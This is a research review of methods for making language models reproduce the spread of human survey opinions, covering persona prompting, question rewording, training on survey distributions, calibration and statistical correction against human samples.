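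The paper's headline 18% improvement is for good matching over random matching. When the team paired Llama's stories with respondents at random, the distance on the first survey was 0.270, which was worse than with no story. A life story seems to help only when it suits the person whose demographics are given with it.

Moon and colleagues found tuned models unsuitable for this work because the models wrote short, evasive stories and then gave only positive, helpful answers. Later projects have kept the base models and extended the stories. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) replaces the single question with a longer interview and has a language model review the replies. *Anamnesis* (2026) offers the whole procedure as an open-source platform.

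### Does rewording the question add disagreement or noise?

Jang and colleagues propose Prompt-Perturbed Argyle, named after the lead author of the first silicon sampling study, for researchers who need separate answers from a tuned model. For each persona, it randomly picks one of four option orders, one of three phrasings and one of three ways of placing the persona in the prompt, whereas the usual method shows every persona the same version of a question. It needs no extra model calls because each persona still answers once.

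On 100 OpinionQA questions, this reduced GPT-4o's average TVD by 21%, from 0.46 to 0.36. The percentages that GPT-4o stated directly were still much more accurate, with an average TVD of 0.22. In a smaller test, varying the order alone produced 60% of the gain, varying the phrasing alone produced 56%, and varying both produced nearly all of it. Changes to spacing, punctuation and the prompt's opening words produced only 13%.

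A lower error doesn't prove that the new answers represent disagreement. Suppose 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B, while every persona chooses A. Replacing the personas with coin flips would reduce the TVD from 0.40 to 0.10 without adding any information about people.

Jang and colleagues therefore checked whether the added variety followed political lines. If it were only noise, it should have blurred the differences between Democratic and Republican personas, but the number of questions on which the two groups differed significantly rose from 27 to 33 out of 50. The direction of the difference also matched Pew's on 76% of the 25 questions compared, up from 64%, an improvement of only three questions.

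In two open models, the pooled answers also moved closer to the percentages the model itself stated. For Qwen3-8B, the TVD between the two fell from 0.507 to 0.291, and the pooled answers were then closer to the stated percentages than to a uniform guess (0.360). This is weaker evidence, because noise would also move the answers toward stated percentages that were fairly even.

The added variety is probably a mixture of disagreement and noise. Raising the temperature added much less entropy, but reduced the error by a similar amount per unit of entropy. Rewording increased Qwen2.5's error from 0.150 to 0.222 on eight questions with only two options, although all three open models in that test improved on questions with three or four options. Jang and colleagues cannot explain why reordering the options changes a persona's answer. The method can improve a pooled sample, but a single persona's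 answer may depend on which version of the question it received.

### More personas or more detailed ones?

*More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) varied how detailed the personas were separately from how they interacted. Seven chat models answered 100 open-ended questions taken from real chatbot conversations. The personas ranged from a one-sentence occupation to a 150-word biography. Another model extracted the individual opinions from the replies, and Yao measured how far apart these opinions were in meaning.

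In most models, the occupation alone produced most of the gain in diversity. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location reduced diversity in three of the seven models, which fits Bhattacharyya and colleagues' finding that detail can make personas more alike. Full biographies restored some diversity. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1, or telling the model to consider diverse perspectives, had almost no effect.

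Using more personas worked better than describing each one at greater length. When Yao split 20 personas into four groups, 59% to 82% of the kinds of opinion in one group were missing from another. When one set of replies was split at random, about 30% were missing, so chance explains only part of the difference between groups.

Group discussion removed much of the variety that the personas had introduced. Compared with no personas, full biographies increased the number of distinct kinds of opinion by 82% in three-round interviews and 46% in single replies, but by only 15% in group discussions. Telling the participants to disagree did not spread their opinions further apart than a neutral instruction did. But interviews and discussions produced largely different opinions, so a researcher who wants a wide range of views could run both.

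Yao's measures count a view held by one person in a hundred the same as a view held by half the public. They are useful for finding arguments that a questionnaire should cover, but they can't show whether a simulated population resembles a real one.

### Training on whole distributions

A more direct remedy is to train a model on survey results. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, built SubPOP, a dataset with 3,229 Pew questions for training and 133 General Social Survey questions for testing. Each training example pairs a question and one of 22 American groups with the share of that group that chose each answer.

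If H(i) is the group's share for option i and M(i) is the probability the model gives to that option's letter, training minimizes the forward KL divergence:

loss = Σ H(i) log( H(i) / M(i) ).

If a group splits 60 to 40 and the model answers 90 to 10, the loss is 0.31. The loss is zero only when the model also answers 60 to 40.

Training the base model Llama 2 7B on each group's full distribution of answers reduced its distance from the human answers on OpinionQA from 0.173 to 0.106. When the team trained it only on each group's most popular answer, the distance was still 0.163.

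The table compares the base and chat versions of that model. The figures are Wasserstein distances on a smaller scale than Anthology's, so they are best compared with the uniform guess.

| Source of answers | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Base model, before training | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Chat model, before training | 0.308 | 0.383 |
| Base model, after training | 0.106 | 0.121 |
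| Chat model, after training | 0.109 | 0.148 |
| *Resampled human answers* | *0.031* | *0.033* |

Before training, the base model was barely better than a uniform guess, and the chat model was far worse because it put too much probability on one letter. After training, the two models performed almost equally well on OpinionQA, but the base model was still better on the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. Training therefore repaired most of the damage from post-training in this small, old pair of models.

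The model also improved on groups that were absent from the training data. SubPOP's training data includes no age groups, yet training closed an average of 45% of the gap between the model's error on age groups and the lower bound set by resampling human answers, compared with 47% for the groups it was trained on. Naming an education level in the prompt steered the trained model toward people with that education, even for levels outside the training set, but had not steered the base model.

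More training data would help, but with diminishing returns. Training on a quarter of the data produced about three-quarters of the improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral 7B would need 25 times as much data to reduce its distance from 0.096 to 0.07. Both test sets are American polls, so the results may not carry over to other countries or to very different questions.

### Stretching a small survey

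A researcher who has already surveyed some people needs to know whether a model's estimates are more accurate than that sample's. Huang, Li and Shao (2025) made this comparison, which earlier work had often left out, in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*. They drew between 1,000 and 4,000 respondents from each of five large surveys and tried to estimate the full survey's results for many small groups.

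The sample alone had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.135 from the full results. Prompting Qwen3-4B without training gave 0.808. Training it on the sample the way SubPOP did gave 0.121, only a little better than the sample alone. Huang and colleagues' method reduced the distance to 0.106.

The method starts with SubPOP-style training, then uses data from larger groups to correct the model's predictions for smaller ones. Suppose the sample contains only ten rural women over 60, too few to represent that group reliably. If rural people in many other groups are less satisfied with the government than otherwise similar urban people, the method estimates the rural women's answers by applying that typical difference to the answers of urban women over 60. It then trains the model to bring its prediction for the rural women closer to this estimate.

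With this method, surveys needed 53% to 69% fewer respondents for similar accuracy. The method improved on the raw sample for at least 94% of the groups in every survey, while SubPOP-style training did so for 48% to 63% of them. The advantage was smaller when the model had to predict the answers of a new population, and it became marginal once the sample was large.

The method's theory assumes that each attribute has its own separate effect. If living in the countryside affects old and young women differently, the borrowed shift could be wrong for the subgroup a researcher cares about. Ordinary regression models can also share information between groups, but the study's baselines don't include one, so it is unclear how much of the saving depends on the language model.

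Kambhatla and colleagues leave the model unchanged and correct its output, so their method also works for models available only through a developer's interface. They fit a regression that predicts the human percentage for an option from the model's percentage. For example, it might turn 90% into 60% and 10% into 30%, which are then rescaled to 67% and 33% so that they add up to 100%.

This supervised calibration raised the OpinionQA score by an average of 16.3% across 15 models and three surveys, and one to ten human distributions were often enough to train it. Pooled single answers benefited most. Among the five main models, with no group named in the prompt, their average score rose from 0.640 to 0.846, while the score for stated percentages rose from 0.801 to 0.851.

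Some of this gain may come from flattening the answers. On the World Values Survey, several models ended with the same score, 0.803. That would happen if the regression predicted about the same share for every option, regardless of the model's answers.

Calibration also worsened the fit for some groups. In a survey about science, the average score for stated percentages rose from 0.697 to 0.811 for Central Africa but fell from 0.856 to 0.826 for Australia and New Zealand, and from 0.862 to 0.841 for Northern Europe. Kambhatla and colleagues used one regression for all groups, so a correction that helped poorly matched groups could harm those that already fit well. They suggest that correcting each group separately would work better, but this would require human data from every group.

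### Training on individual answers

A model can learn from individual people's choices as well as from distributions. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on more than 10 million choices from psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than the original Llama did, and it kept an advantage in experiments with a new cover story, a changed structure or a topic that wasn't in its training data.

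On SimBench, which tests predictions about whole populations, Centaur scored 8.54, compared with 1.2 for the base Llama and 16.56 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Training on human choices therefore helped, but general instruction tuning helped about twice as much. Learning to predict a participant's next choice from their earlier ones doesn't necessarily teach a model to predict how a population's answers will be distributed.

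In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen and colleagues (2025) try to teach models the more general skill of matching whatever distribution a prompt describes. They collected more than 90 tasks with many valid answers, ranging from people's preferences to random numbers. Each training text describes a task and lists several examples from the same source, and the model learns to predict each answer in turn. No answer counts as the best one, so the model has to learn how the answers are spread and update its predictions as more examples appear. The resulting models often outperformed both base and ordinary tuned models at adapting to new distributions and at matching human answers on new datasets.

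Even ordinary supervised training can restore variety if the examples come from the population of interest. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports training four small instruction-tuned models on individual answers from three large surveys. The researchers measured variety by the probability that two independent answers to the same question match:

match probability = Σ p(i)².

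If people split 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 across four answers, the probability that two of them chosen at random give the same answer (the match probability) is 0.30. A model that always gives one answer has a match probability of 1, which is 3.3 times the human figure. Before training, the typical ratio of model to human match probability was between 1.6 and 2.9 for three of the four models. After training on about 3,000 examples, the typical ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey.

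A smaller training set can move a model away from the human level of variety. Qwen3.5-2B started close to that level, but early training on the General Social Survey raised its ratio to 2.22 before further examples brought it back down. Training can also correct too much variety, but the evidence for this comes from programming, where two Qwen models started with solutions more varied than people's and then moved toward the human level.

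The paper also proves that the difference between the two match probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence between the human distribution and the model's. If the divergence is 0.01, for example, the match probabilities differ by at most 0.1. A small difference in match probabilities doesn't guarantee a small divergence, because a model can have the right amount of variety and still give the wrong opinions.

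### Choosing a method for the task

The best starting point depends on what the researcher needs from the simulation.

| What the researcher needs | Where to start | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of a whole population | Percentages stated by a capable tuned model, corrected with human data | Remembered poll results and overly even percentages |
| Free-text replies | A base model with many matched life stories | Unusable replies and personas that have too little effect |
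| Agents that interact | Opinions assigned before the conversation begins | Agreement that comes from the discussion itself |
| Answers from a named subgroup | A small survey of that subgroup, extended by a model trained on distributions | Assumptions borrowed from other groups |

If no base model is available for free-text work, rewording the question can make a tuned model's replies more varied. Jang and colleagues tested this on five open-ended tasks with four models. Paraphrasing raised entropy by an average of 0.98 nats, while changing spacing and punctuation raised it by 0.01. They had no human replies for comparison, so their tests don't show whether the more varied replies are also more realistic.

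Agents that interact need stable opinions, so random rewording is risky if an agent has to answer the same question twice. A researcher could instead ask a tuned model for a group's percentages, have ordinary software draw an answer for each agent, and write that answer into the agent's prompt. When Jang and colleagues had software draw from distributions given in the prompt, the average TVD was only 0.03. But drawing each answer separately would lose the links between a person's opinions, so it would be better to copy complete sets of answers from real respondents where these exist.

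Assigning opinions to agents sets only their starting point. The model still has to predict how they will behave, and base models were usually better than tuned models at predicting people's behaviour in games with several rounds. A researcher who can get a base model to keep to the required format should therefore compare it with a tuned one.

### Access and formatting

Developers rarely release the base versions of their strongest models. Moon and colleagues point out that they could provide access by preserving an earlier version, since every tuned model began as a base model. SubPOP-style training also requires access to a model's parameters, so users of closed models can only use prompting and calibration.

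Base models also take more work to use because they follow instructions and formats poorly. Moon and colleagues had to adjust the sampling settings to get varied stories without contradictions. Researchers who use base models should report how many replies they discarded.

### Checking against people

None of these remedies removes the need for human data. A researcher should test the model on the same kind of result the study will report, with questions and people that were not used to choose the prompt or train the model.

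Hullman and colleagues (2026) distinguish between trying to make simulated answers interchangeable with human ones and using a human sample to statistically correct the final estimate. Better prompts and further training, which take the first approach, can support exploratory work, but they don't provide the guarantees researchers normally need to confirm a hypothesis. Statistical correction can provide them if its assumptions hold.

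A simple correction works like this:

corrected average = simulated average for everyone + average of (human answer − simulated answer) among the people surveyed.

Suppose a model simulates 10,000 people and predicts that 70% of them support a policy. The researcher then interviews 500 of these people and finds that 58% support it, whereas the model had predicted 71% for the same 500. The correction is 58 − 71 = −13 points, so the estimate for the whole population becomes 57%. If the 500 were chosen at random, this estimate has no systematic error even when the model is badly biased.

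A more accurate simulator saves more interviews. With a very large simulated sample and the best possible weighting, the correction reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between real and simulated answers. The answers of Peng and colleagues' most detailed digital copies had an average correlation of 0.197 with those of the people they represented. At that level, 500 interviews plus the simulation would be about as precise as 520 interviews alone. With a correlation of 0.7, the same combination would be about as precise as 980 interviews alone.
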